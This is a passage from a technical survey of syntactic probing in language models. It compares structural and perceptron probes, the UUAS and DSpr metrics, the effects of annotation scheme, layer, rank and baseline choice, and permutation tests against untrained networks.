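A parser's score on BERT's vectors does not by itself show how much BERT and the parser each contribute. Training the same parser on simpler vectors, with the same treebank, keeps the parser's opportunity to learn roughly constant, so any difference in score reflects how useful the vectors are to that parser. The conclusions one can draw from the difference depend on whether the parser has a layer that combines information across words.

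A deep parser can learn a great deal of syntax even when its inputs are fixed word vectors, so these vectors are a demanding baseline for BERT. A clear lead for BERT would mean that its vectors supply something the parser could not learn as well from the treebank, which might be syntax or better information about word meaning. A result with no lead would be harder to interpret, since the parser may have learned from the treebank whatever BERT's vectors would have supplied. The RH Probe's results with word2vec are compatible with this explanation.

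Without a layer that adds context, the parser cannot make up for context missing from its input. Higher accuracy with the language model's vectors than with fixed word vectors therefore shows that the model has added something useful. But that could be word order alone, so a fairer baseline would also include some context, such as the vectors of an untrained encoder.

The comparison also has to be fair to both representations. Kunz and Kuhlmann's doubled embeddings show that vector length can change the ranking when data are scarce, and settings chosen for one representation may put another at a disadvantage. It also helps to test the parser on vectors from which the tree is easy to compute. A parser that fails even on these, as the RH Probe did, cannot be used to show what a representation lacks.

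One could test the context-only hypothesis more directly by giving a parser without an LSTM the fixed vectors of each word and its three neighbours on either side. These vectors would identify nearby words at least as reliably as BERT's do, but would contain no syntax computed by a language model. If the parser were still clearly more accurate with BERT's vectors, the identity of words within that window could not explain the difference.

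## Comparing probes under identical settings

A deep parser differs from a structural probe in its layers, number of parameters and loss, so any of these could explain a difference between their scores. Hall Maudslay and colleagues changed only the loss. They trained a structural probe and a perceptron probe on the same vectors and treebanks. Each probe consisted of a single matrix B that defines a distance between words. The perceptron probe uses the loss from a dependency parser published in 2005.

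The vectors came from the final layer of multilingual BERT. The trees came from Universal Dependencies (UD) treebanks for Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish.

### Two losses for the same matrix

The structural probe's loss compares every predicted distance in a sentence with the true one. The perceptron probe's loss compares the total length of two trees:

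loss = Σ d_B over the edges of the correct tree − Σ d_B over the edges of the predicted tree

The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree, so its total length cannot exceed that of the correct tree. The loss is zero when the two trees match and grows as the correct tree becomes longer than the predicted one.

In the invented distances for *The nurse opened a window*, the four correct edges have predicted lengths of 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 0.8, which add up to 4.4. The predicted tree contains opened–a (1.3) instead of opened–window (1.6), so its length is 4.1 and the loss is 0.3. To reduce the loss, training has to shorten opened–window or lengthen opened–a. The three edges that the trees share cancel out, and the other five pairs do not enter the loss. The structural probe's loss includes all ten pairs, so it also penalises a distance of 3.2 between *The* and *a*, which are four edges apart.

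The perceptron probe had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had the higher DSpr in all nine. The two probes' matrices have the same number of parameters, so a difference in size cannot explain either result.

### Why the two metrics disagree

Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that the perceptron probe only has to mark each pair of words as "near" or "far" to reach zero loss, because the spanning-tree algorithm will link the near pairs. If the tree for four words is a chain from A to B to C to D, for example, the probe can mark A-B, B-C and C-D as near and the other three pairs as far.

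| Pair | A–B | B–C | C–D | A–C | B–D | A–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicted | near | near | near | far | far | far |

The algorithm recovers all three edges, so the UUAS is 100%. But the probe does not predict a longer distance for A–D than for A–C and B–D, which lowers the rank correlation to 0.95 when we rank all six pairs together. It is 0.93 with Hewitt and Manning's method, which calculates a correlation for each word and averages them.

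The penalty increases with the length of the chain. In a chain of ten words, near-or-far predictions still give a UUAS of 100%, but the average correlation falls to 0.70. Real trees branch, so their distances are usually shorter than those in a chain and the penalty is smaller. The penalty may still help explain why the perceptron probe had an especially low DSpr in Japanese and Arabic. Hall Maudslay and colleagues speculate that the cause was that sentences in those two treebanks are longer on average.

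They tested the near-or-far explanation by replacing the predicted distances with edge counts from the predicted tree. In the chain above, this would restore the correct distances of 1, 2 and 3. After the conversion, the mean difference in DSpr across the nine languages was only 0.0006, in favour of the perceptron probe. The structural probe's lead therefore came almost entirely from distances that the perceptron loss does not train its probe to predict.

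The perceptron probe's advantage in UUAS also disappeared after the conversion, which is harder to explain. This is probably because one wrong edge can distort many distances. In the predicted tree for *The nurse opened a window*, one of the four edges is wrong, but six of the ten distances are. The number of distorted distances depends on where the wrong edge is, whereas UUAS counts every edge equally. A probe can therefore get more edges right than another and still have equally poor distances. The perceptron probe may also have done better in some languages and worse in others, which the mean would hide.

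Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS, partly because parsing researchers already understand it well, but the better metric depends on the claim being tested. DSpr more directly tests Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis that distances in the vector space match distances in the tree. UUAS is more suitable for the claim that a linear map can make grammatically connected words closer than unconnected ones. The structural probe's UUAS understates how well a linear map can do this, since another matrix of the same size scores 11.1 points higher on the same English vectors.

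### Does the perceptron loss impose trees?

One of the paper's reviewers objected that the perceptron loss builds the tree constraint into the probe, so the probe's success would no longer show whether it had discovered trees "organically". Hall Maudslay and colleagues call this concern valid but reply that it applies equally to the structural probe, which learns from distances computed from the same trees.

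They are right about the training data, and both probes also use a spanning-tree algorithm at test time. That algorithm returns a tree for any set of distances, including random ones, so getting a tree is not by itself evidence that the representations encode syntax.

The two losses require different things of the vectors, though. At zero loss, the structural probe's distances would already be those of a tree before any algorithm processed them, while the perceptron probe's distances would only need to have the correct minimum spanning tree. The reviewer's concern is therefore reasonable when someone claims that the vector space has the geometry of a tree. A high UUAS from either probe is weak evidence for that claim, and researchers who make it should report how well the distances themselves fit those in the tree.

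### Five studies, five sets of settings

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained syntactic probes on 32 language models to find out whether probe scores predict grammatical behaviour. Few comparisons in the literature are as controlled. The table compares their settings with those of four studies discussed earlier. The English Web Treebank contains text from sources such as blogs and online journals.

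| Study | Models and layers | Treebank and annotation | Subword pooling | Probe rank | Metric and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Manning | ELMo, BERT-base, BERT-large; best layer | Penn Treebank, Stanford Dependencies | Average | Varied; no gain beyond 64 or 128 | UUAS 82.5%, DSpr 0.86 (BERT-large, layer 15) |
| Hall Maudslay and colleagues | Multilingual BERT; final layer | UD treebanks in nine languages | Not in main text | No value in main text | UUAS and DSpr, plotted; perceptron probe 11.1 UUAS points ahead in English |
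| *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* | Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, BERT-large; layer 16 | English Web Treebank, UD | Average | No value given | Share of correct edges recovered, plotted by type of edge |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 32 models; best layer | Penn Treebank, UD trees from an automatic parser | Not stated | 256 | UUAS and UAS, plotted by layer |
| *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* | 13 models; every layer | English Web Treebank, UD | Average | 64 | UUAS 56–67%, DSpr 0.65–0.76 (best layers) |

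The first and last rows don't establish that BERT-large represents syntax better than models up to 80 times its size, because any of several other differences could account for some of the gap in scores. The rows differ in the text, the annotation and the probe's rank, and the first score comes from a test set while the last comes from a validation set. All 13 models in the last row also read from left to right, whereas BERT processes the whole sentence at once.

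The trees may also differ in reliability. Human annotators produced the trees in the English Web Treebank, but Agarwal and colleagues ran an automatic parser, Stanza, on the Penn Treebank's sentences and treated its output as correct. Their probes therefore score higher for reproducing Stanza's mistakes than for avoiding them.

They also subtracted each word's input embedding from its vector at every later layer to reduce the influence of the word's meaning. The other four studies do not report this step. The subtraction removes one direct source of information about word identity, although later layers may have copied the same information into a different part of the vector.

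Even two scores from the same paper can be hard to compare. Agarwal and colleagues trained another linear probe to choose each word's head, using a classification loss. Its UAS was generally higher than the structural probe's UUAS, even though UAS is the stricter measure. Like the perceptron probe, it was trained with a loss that targets attachments, and it recovered them better than the structural probe did. But only their UAS counts punctuation, which could explain part of the difference.

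The training procedures also differ. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* used a learning rate of 0.005 for 30 epochs (passes through the training data). *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* used 0.001 for up to 100 epochs, and Agarwal and colleagues used 0.0001 for up to 300. None of these choices is clearly wrong, but a probe that stops training far from its best solution will make a representation look worse than it is.

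### Annotation scheme

Universal Dependencies (UD) generally makes content words the heads of phrases, so *in* attaches to *Paris* in the phrase *in Paris*. Stanford Dependencies, the older scheme in the first row of the table, makes *in* the head. An alternative version of UD, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), does the same.

The choice between UD and SUD changes how well a probe can score from word order alone. In *She slept in the park*, the UD edges are She–slept, slept–park, in–park and the–park. Linking each word to the next recovers two of the four. Under SUD, the edges are She–slept, slept–in, in–park and the–park, and the same rule recovers three. The rule's score rises from 50% to 75%, although the sentence and the vectors are the same.

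The annotation scheme can even change the parses of examples that researchers use to explain the method. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence *The chef who went to the store was out of food*, in which *chef* and *was* share an edge. In UD, the subject and the form of *be* both attach to the predicate that follows *be*, so the distance between *chef* and *was* would be 2.

According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, Kulmizev and colleagues (2020) trained structural probes on both versions of UD and found that BERT and ELMo did better with standard UD than with SUD in most languages. If the sentence about the park is typical, linking neighbouring words should give higher accuracy on SUD, so that shortcut would not explain why the models did better with standard UD.

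The scheme limited which sentences Agarwal and colleagues could use when they tested whether a probe could find the edge between a subject and the verb that agrees with it. In a clause such as *the plays have alarmed her*, *have* agrees with *plays*, but UD attaches *plays* to *alarmed*. They had to drop all sentences of this kind, and kept 236 of the 1,000 sentence pairs in one test suite and 345 of the 1,000 in the other.

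A probe can also detect differences that its annotation scheme ignores. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* compares questions such as *What did she see him eat?*, *What did she expect him to eat?* and *What did she think he ate?* In all three, a single UD edge connects the embedded subject (*him* or *he*) to its verb. At most layers of all 13 models, the probes placed the two words farther apart in the *expect* type than in the *see* type, and closer together in the *think* type. The paper attributes the pattern to clause boundaries that a different grammatical theory recognises. Whether or not this explanation is right, the structural probe's loss would count these consistent differences as errors, because the UD distance is 1 in each case.

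### Choice of layer

The choice of layer can reverse a comparison between models. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) reports scores for the last layer of BERT and BERT-large from a linear structural probe and a nonlinear one based on a radial basis function (RBF). The table lists the UUAS from each probe beside Hewitt and Manning's scores for the best layers.

| Probe and layer | BERT | BERT-large |
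|---|---|---|
| Linear, best layer (Hewitt and Manning) | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| Linear, last layer | 66.65 | 60.10 |
| RBF, last layer | 69.71 | 60.77 |

BERT-large leads by 2.7 points when each model's best layer is used, but trails by more than 6 points when the last layer is used. The papers' other settings may differ, so scores in the first row can't safely be compared with those in the other two. Scores within each row can still be compared, and the higher-scoring model differs between rows.

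Hall Maudslay and colleagues used only the last layer of multilingual BERT. Both probes received the same vectors, so this choice doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the 11.1-point gap might be larger or smaller in a middle layer, where syntax is usually easier to extract.

Using the same layer number for every model doesn't solve the problem, because models differ in depth. Layer 16 is halfway through Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, which have 32 layers, but two-thirds of the way through BERT-large, which has 24. Comparing models at the same relative depth is also risky, because it could easily miss a model's best layer. Agarwal and colleagues found that most layers of the largest T5 model they tested had a low UUAS, while its best layer exceeded 0.7.

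Researchers can instead probe every layer and use the best one, as Hewitt and Manning did, but they need to choose that layer using separate data from the final score. Agarwal and colleagues picked each model's best layer by its score on the Penn Treebank test set, which biases that score upwards. The bias is probably small because the test set has 2,416 sentences, and their main analysis applied the chosen probes to different sentences.

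*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* calls reporting only the peak layer opportunistic. In every model it tested, the distance between *what* and the embedded subject differed most between *expect* and *see* questions at one layer, and between *think* and *see* questions at another. The paper therefore reports the share of layers at which an effect appears. For UUAS, plotting the score at every layer similarly lets readers see whether a model's best layer is an exception.

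### Width, rank and the number of parameters

A probe that maps vectors of width m into k dimensions has k × m parameters. Two probes of equal rank can therefore differ greatly in size, as this table shows for vectors of two common widths.

| Rank | Width 768 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49,152 | 262,144 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 1,048,576 |
| Full | 589,824 | 16,777,216 |

Structural probes for models of different widths can have the same rank or the same number of parameters, but not both. Agarwal and colleagues used rank 256 throughout, so the probe for a model of width 4,096 had more than five times as many parameters as the probe for a model of width 768. The extra parameters could help the wider model's probe learn the task from the treebank. To have the same number of parameters as the narrower model's probe, it would need rank 48. Accuracy for BERT was still rising at that rank,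 so 48 dimensions might be too few to represent the tree.

The parameter count is only a rough measure of capacity. Rotating the output of B leaves every distance unchanged, so the probe depends only on the product BᵀB, which has km − k(k − 1)/2 free parameters. A full-rank probe on BERT-large, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers, and a rank-256 probe on a model of width 4,096 both have 1,048,576 entries, but the first has 524,800 free parameters and the second has 1,015,936.

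The practical effect may be small. Agarwal and colleagues also trained an orthogonal structural probe, which rotates the vectors at full width and then rescales each dimension. At width 4,096 it has 16 times as many entries as their rank-256 probe, although keeping the matrix close to a rotation removes roughly half of that freedom. The two probes gave largely similar results, and their scores on a separate set of English sentences were strongly correlated across models. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the additional dimensions are not critical. Plotting UUAS against rank for each model would show whether this holds in a new comparison.

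### Pooling, classifiers and the amount of training data

Language models split rare words into pieces, each with its own vector, but a treebank has one entry per word. Researchers usually average the pieces' vectors. In a left-to-right model, only the last piece's vector can reflect the whole word, so averaging mixes in vectors computed before the model had processed all of it. BERT doesn't have this problem because each piece's vector can reflect the whole word. The same method of combining vectors may therefore suit one type of model better than another.

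Alignment can also change the test set. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* excludes 1,075 of the treebank's 16,622 sentences, either because their words cannot be aligned with the model's tokens or because they contain web or email addresses. Models split words differently, so a fair comparison should use only sentences that can be aligned for every model.

In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) varied the type of classifier and the amount of annotated data, and found that both influenced the results, sometimes substantially. They probed vectors for whole sentences rather than single words, so the size of the effects may not carry over to structural probes. But the amount of training data also changed the ranking of BERT's layers in Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiments on word vectors.

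Studies of syntactic trees vary widely in how much data they use. The Penn Treebank has about 39,800 training sentences, the filtered English Web Treebank has 11,827, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues limited their larger treebanks to 12,000.

### The systematic review

These choices make it difficult to combine results across the literature. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntactic knowledge in Transformer language models, published up to July 2025. It classifies 147 studies that used probing by whether the probes recovered syntactic information, failed to do so or gave mixed results. Of these studies, 85% reported success.

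This figure shows wide agreement among authors, but each study set its own standard of success. A study with strong baselines counts as much as one with no baselines. Graichen and colleagues also note that publication bias may have raised the figure, because researchers are more likely to publish positive findings. The figure cannot show how much syntax a typical model represents or which model represents it best.

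The evidence is also concentrated on a few models and one language. Across the whole review, which includes studies that did not use probes, BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles. Many of the 147 studies may therefore share the same model, and possibly the same weaknesses in their test sentences, so they are not independent tests of whether Transformers in general encode syntax.

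The review's finding about layers is more informative. Among 56 studies that reported where probing worked best, the most common location was the middle layers. The studies used different treebanks and probes, so this pattern is unlikely to depend on one setup. Graichen and colleagues caution that authors draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers differently, and that most describe syntax as stronger in the middle layers rather than confined to them. Many of the studies also use BERT-like models, and a bias common to most probes could produce the same pattern.

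Graichen and colleagues recommend that researchers report complete results and standardise their methods more. They had difficulty comparing studies partly because many papers left out details of their models and methods. The missing ranks and pooling methods in the table of five studies are examples of such omissions.

### A minimal protocol

To compare how easily a probe can extract trees from two language models, an experimenter needs to control at least the following.

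1. **Sentences and trees.** Use the same treebank release, annotation scheme and division into training, validation and test sets. Keep only sentences that align with both models' tokens, and apply one rule for punctuation.
2. **Vectors.** State how the probe's input combines subword pieces, and whether the experimenter rescaled the vectors or subtracted the input embeddings. Apply the same steps to both models.
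3. **Probe.** Use the same form and loss. Try several ranks for each model and report both rank and parameter count.
4. **Training.** Give each model the same number of attempts to find good settings on the validation set, because a learning rate that suits one may not suit the other. Repeat the training with several random seeds.
5. **Layers.** Report every layer, and choose the best one on the validation set.
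6. **Amount of data.** Train on several subsets of the treebank as well as on all of it.
7. **Scores.** Report UUAS and DSpr on the same test sentences, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole sentences, since edges in one sentence are not independent.

Comparing two probes, such as the structural and perceptron probes, requires the same controls, except that the vectors stay the same and the probes differ. The comparison should also include DSpr, calculated after converting the predicted trees back to distances. Without that conversion, a probe scores lower on DSpr because it was not trained to predict distances.

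### What identical settings cannot fix

A shared probe can still favour one model. In the last-layer results above, replacing the linear probe with the RBF probe raised BERT's UUAS by 3.1 points but BERT-large's by only 0.7. Using either probe for both models would follow the protocol, but the gap between the models would be 6.6 points with one probe and 8.9 with the other. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that changing the probe even reversed the ranking of two models on Ancient Greek. Each ranking is valid for the probe that produced it but doesn't show which model encodes more syntax overall.

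Even under identical settings, both probes can use the same shortcuts. If both models' vectors encode which words are adjacent, both probes can recover many edges by linking neighbours. Subtracting one score from the other removes this contribution only if both probes benefit equally, and they may not. One model's probe could reach a UUAS of 70% mostly through edges between neighbours, while another's reaches the same score with fewer of those and more edges that span a clause.

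## Baselines that contain no learned syntax

Two probes with identical settings can still rely on the same shortcut, such as linking neighbouring words. A baseline measures how accurate such a shortcut is by itself. The baselines below keep the correct trees but replace the language model's vectors with inputs that contain no learned syntax, whereas control tasks give the probe random labels.

| Baseline | What it can use | What subtracting it removes |
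|---|---|---|
| Chance | The number of words | Credit for lucky guesses |
| Path | Word order | Credit for linking every word to the next |
| Majority tree | The number of words, and trees from the training set | Credit for common tree shapes |
| Layer 0 | Each word by itself | Credit for facts about individual words |
| Untrained encoder | Words mixed with their context by random weights | Credit for syntax that the probe can work out from such a mixture |

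### Trees that ignore the words

An undirected tree over a sentence of n words contains n−1 of the n(n−1)/2 possible edges, so a method that treats all pairs of words alike finds each correct edge with probability 2/n. This chance baseline gives an expected UUAS of 40% for five-word sentences and 8% for 25-word sentences, so scores on short sentences should be compared with a higher baseline.

The path baseline links each word to the next. Its UUAS of 48.9% on the Penn Treebank test set is far above chance.

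The majority-tree baseline predicts the most common tree among training sentences of the same length. In *The nurse opened a window*, the edges connect words 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 5, and 4 and 5. If that is the most common tree for five-word sentences, the baseline gets every edge right without using any of the words. It works less well on long sentences, which seldom share a tree. A researcher could instead count how often each pair of positions forms an edge at a given length, and predict the tree with the highest total count. This gives the highest UUAS possible on the training sentences with one tree per length.

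### Why random layers score well

The layer-0 baseline is a probe trained on the model's input embeddings. Its score reflects what individual words show about syntax, for example that *the* usually depends on a noun. If the embeddings lack word order, the probe cannot tell which of several nouns *the* depends on, so it may score below the path baseline. BERT adds a position vector to each input embedding, so its layer 0 includes word order and is a more demanding baseline.

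An untrained encoder has the language model's architecture but random weights. It has learned nothing about grammar, yet its vectors contain much that a probe can use. A simplified recurrent network shows why. Let eₜ be the input embedding of word t, and let W and U be random matrices that never change. The network computes each word's vector from its embedding and the previous word's vector:

hₜ = W eₜ + U hₜ₋₁ = W eₜ + U W eₜ₋₁ + U² W eₜ₋₂ + …

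The current word's vector is multiplied by W, and each earlier word's vector is also multiplied by U once for each step back. If U roughly halves the length of a vector, words one, two and three steps back have weights of about 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In a high-dimensional space, random matrices send these contributions in nearly unrelated directions, so a probe can largely separate them.

A second network that reads from right to left does the same for later words. In the nurse sentence, it puts *window* into the vector for *a* with a weight of about 1/2. A probe can then learn from the treebank that an article followed by a noun attaches to that noun. The random network provides only the two words and their order. Real recurrent networks add gates and nonlinear functions, and Transformers mix words through attention, but random versions of both still preserve much of the input.

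Hewitt and Manning's UUAS results show how much this mixing can contribute. ELMo's context-free vectors scored 26.8%, the random layer 59.8%, and the trained first layer 77.0%, so random weights achieved about two-thirds of the improvement. These scores support the claim that training makes trees considerably easier to extract. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that tree-revealing transformations exist for ELMo and BERT "but not in baselines", but the scores differ by degree, and the random layer also scored well above the path baseline.

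### Less training data for the probe

The best early evidence on untrained encoders comes from Zhang and Bowman's *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018). They trained recurrent networks on several tasks, including language modelling and translation, and compared them with networks left at their random initial weights. Their probes were MLPs with one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

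The probes predicted parts of speech and supertags. A supertag comes from combinatory categorial grammar and specifies what a word combines with. The supertag of *opened*, for example, shows that the verb takes a noun phrase on each side. The data contain 1,327 supertags, and a correct sequence of them leaves few possible parses, so supertagging is much closer to parsing than part-of-speech tagging is.

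Zhang and Bowman also varied the number of annotated sentences available to the probe. The table gives accuracies for the first layer of an untrained network and of a two-directional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The "lookup" columns give the accuracy of assigning each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

| Probe's training data | Tagging: lookup | Untrained | Trained | Supertags: lookup | Untrained | Trained |
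|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe trains on all the data, the language model's tagging accuracy is only 3.0 points higher than the untrained network's. With 1% of the data, the gap is 20.3 points, and the untrained network falls below the lookup table. Zhang and Bowman suggest that a probe with plenty of data memorises configurations of neighbouring words together with their tags, and that a small training set contains too few configurations for this.

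To test this, they trained classifiers to identify nearby words from a single vector, choosing among about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The classifiers did worse with vectors from every trained network than with vectors from the untrained ones. The language models' advantage in tagging therefore cannot come from making neighbouring words easier to identify. This counts against Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis, at least for these networks and tasks. It does not rule out a similar hypothesis, that a vector could record that the next word is a noun without recording which noun. A classifier using such a vector would do badly at identifying words and well at tagging, even though the vector would not represent a tree.

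An untrained network's accuracy is not a lower limit for trained networks, because training can make a property harder to extract. A probe reached 70.2% accuracy on tagging from the second layer of one autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input sentence, compared with 90.5% from the second layer of an untrained network. The baseline also needs the same context as the model. A left-to-right language model reached at most 84.9% on supertags, slightly less than the untrained network's 85.4%, but the untrained network processed the sentence in both directions.

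Comparisons between layers also need a baseline. Even in the untrained networks, probe accuracy for parts of speech was about three points higher on the first layer than on the second. A similar pattern in a trained model may therefore come partly from the architecture.

### Wider vectors and trained word embeddings

*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) extended the comparison to sentence vectors, built by combining pretrained word embeddings in random ways. One method multiplied every word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results, discarding word order. Two others used random recurrent networks, one an LSTM and the other an echo state network, which is designed so that the influence of earlier words fades.

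They compared these with two trained sentence encoders, InferSent and SkipThought. Three of their probing tasks concern syntax: predicting the depth of the parse tree, identifying the sequence of phrases at its top (20 options), and detecting whether two adjacent words have been swapped. Accuracies are percentages.

| Encoder | Dimensions | Tree depth | Top phrases | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
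| Pooled word embeddings | 300 | 32.0 | 62.7 | 50.0 |
| Random projection | 4,096 | 33.0 | 71.3 | 49.8 |
| Random LSTM | 4,096 | 35.6 | 76.2 | 55.2 |
| Echo state network | 4,096 | 36.9 | 76.2 | 62.9 |
| InferSent | 4,096 | 37.1 | 78.2 | 57.3 |
| SkipThought | 4,800 | 39.5 | 82.1 | 69.4 |

InferSent beats the best random encoder by 0.2 points on tree depth and 2.0 on top phrases, but does worse than it at detecting swapped words. SkipThought has a clearer lead on all three tasks, even though it used older word embeddings.

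The random projection scores 8.6 points higher than the pooled embeddings on top phrases, although it has no more access to word order. Wieting and Kiela cite Cover's (1965) theorem that mapping data nonlinearly into more dimensions makes classes more likely to be linearly separable. A classifier trained on wider vectors also has more parameters. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend a random baseline with as many dimensions as the encoder under test.

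Their random encoders still contained a good deal of learned information, because the word embeddings had been trained on large amounts of text. An "untrained" model may have random layers above trained embeddings, as here and in Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo, or it may have only random parameters, as in Li and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2. A trained model's lead over the first type of baseline shows what its layers have learned to do with the embeddings, but its lead over the second may come entirely from the embeddings.

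### Testing against 100 random networks

A probe's score on an untrained network varies slightly with the network's random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with untrained networks into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of comparisons found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs.

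The test works as follows:

1. Train a probe on the language model and record its score, T_obs.
2. Reset the network's weights at random, train a new probe on the same task and record its score.
3. Repeat the second step B times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least T_obs) / (B + 1).

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network as one of the draws, so p can never be zero. If four of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 5/101, or 0.0495. If none does, p is 1/101, or 0.0099, the smallest value possible with 100 networks. A researcher who tests many layers may need a smaller p. For example, a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires p to be at most 0.05/12, or 0.0042, which is impossible with fewer than 239 random networks.

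The part-of-speech experiment used 500 sentences and a linear probe for each layer of BERT-base, with 100 random versions of BERT for comparison. As in earlier work, accuracy was highest in the middle layers. Only those layers scored significantly higher than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than over a majority baseline. In the paper's sentiment experiment, which used film reviews, every layer of BERT easily beat random guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks.

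The paper warns against concluding that BERT's other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is linearly available from the word embeddings and remains after random layers. Unlike a comparison with guessing, the test doesn't credit the model with information that was already in its input.

Other ways of randomising a network test other claims. In a third experiment, the paper predicted the coordinates of places from the vectors of Pythia-160m. It kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The output of the trained layers explained slightly more than the embeddings did, so the embeddings accounted for most of the result.

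A low p-value indicates that a random network is unlikely to reach the score, but it doesn't measure the size of the lead. Random networks can give very similar scores. Zhang and Bowman's two untrained networks differed by only 0.1 points on tagging with the full data, so even a lead of half a point could be significant.

### Interpreting a small gap

Suppose a probe scores 93.7% on an untrained encoder and 96.7% on a trained one. The score of 96.7% is poor evidence of anything the model has learned, because a probe scores almost as high when the encoder's weights are random, but the small gap does not show that the model has learned little.

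The gap between the trained and untrained encoders may be small because the probe had enough data to learn the task on its own. When Zhang and Bowman, who reported these two scores, reduced the data, the gap grew nearly sevenfold. The gap may also be small because little room remained for improvement. The probe mistagged 6.3% of words with the untrained encoder and 3.3% with the trained one, so training removed almost half of the errors. Or the model may encode syntactic information in a form that the probe cannot extract, as RemBERT seems to.

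For these reasons, a small gap between trained and untrained vectors on tagging is much weaker evidence that learned syntax is absent than a small gap on whole trees, measured with several amounts of training data and more than one type of probe. Even the gap on whole trees would show only that training has not made trees easier for those probes to extract, because by the uniqueness argument the trained and untrained vectors hold the same total information about the tree.

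Small gaps are also uncertain because the baseline is an estimate. Braun encountered this problem when using probes to detect whether language models had seen benchmark questions during training. The method subtracted an estimated baseline, but the significance test treated that baseline as exact. Across different random splits of the data, the baseline estimate varied more than the tested quantity did under the null hypothesis. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

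A large gap between a probe's accuracy on a trained model and on a baseline is also ambiguous, because training teaches the model more than syntax. The model also learns which words have similar meanings and which categories words belong to, and both can help a probe find edges. Researchers also need to recalculate baselines whenever they change the test sentences, for instance by replacing content words with invented ones.

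### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline score can hide what a representation adds. Suppose a label has four equally likely values, or 2 bits of uncertainty, and the word supplies one bit while the context supplies the other. A probe on the input embeddings can extract only the word's bit. A probe on a later layer can extract only the context's bit, because word identity is hard to read from that layer. Each probe leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the difference between their scores is zero, even though the later layer contains information about the context that the embeddings lack.

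*Conditional probing* solves this by giving the baseline to both probes. Let B be the baseline vector and R the representation. The ordinary comparison and the conditional one are:

baselined: score(R) − score(B)

conditional: score([B; R]) − score([B; 0])

The square brackets mean that the probe receives two vectors joined end to end. In the second term, a constant such as a vector of zeros replaces the representation, so both probes have inputs of the same size. In the example, the probe with both vectors leaves no uncertainty and the probe with only the baseline leaves 1 bit, so the representation adds 1 bit beyond what B already supplies.

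If the score is negative cross-entropy, the conditional difference estimates how much usable information the representation R adds about the label beyond the baseline B, for probes of the chosen type. Pimentel and colleagues made a baselined comparison, measuring the gain over a word-type control. With an ideal probe, the conditional and baselined methods would agree whenever R determines B, because a probe that could already recover the word from R would not benefit from receiving it again. The methods differ in practice because real probes are limited.

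An untrained encoder's vectors could replace layer 0 as the baseline B. The method would then measure what the trained vectors add for a probe that already has the words and a random mixture of their context. Measuring this for trees requires a probe that assigns them probabilities, such as the attentional probe. A structural probe could also take the joined vectors, but it would give a difference in UUAS rather than an amount of information.

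### A floor and a ceiling

Even a well-measured gain is hard to judge without knowing how large it could have been. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each probe score between two reference points. The researcher first declares a restricted set of inputs, O, such as the length of a sentence. The floor is the best score anyone could get from O alone, and the ceiling is the best score from the full input, I. The distance between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

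U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg scores predictions with R², the share of a quantity's variance that they explain. For a quantity T, the floor is 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T), and the ceiling is the same expression with I in place of O. These values are usually unknown, so Garg estimates them by training several kinds of predictor directly on O and on I.

In one experiment, Garg could calculate both the floor and the ceiling exactly. Small Transformers estimated an effect from the results of several simulated studies that had measured it. The probe's target was the studies' combined precision, which depends on the sampling error each study reported and on how much the true effect varied between studies. The model had to infer that variation. The floor used only the reported errors, and the ceiling also used the studies' results. Garg then repeated the test on data with more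 sampling error.

| Data | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| More sampling error | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

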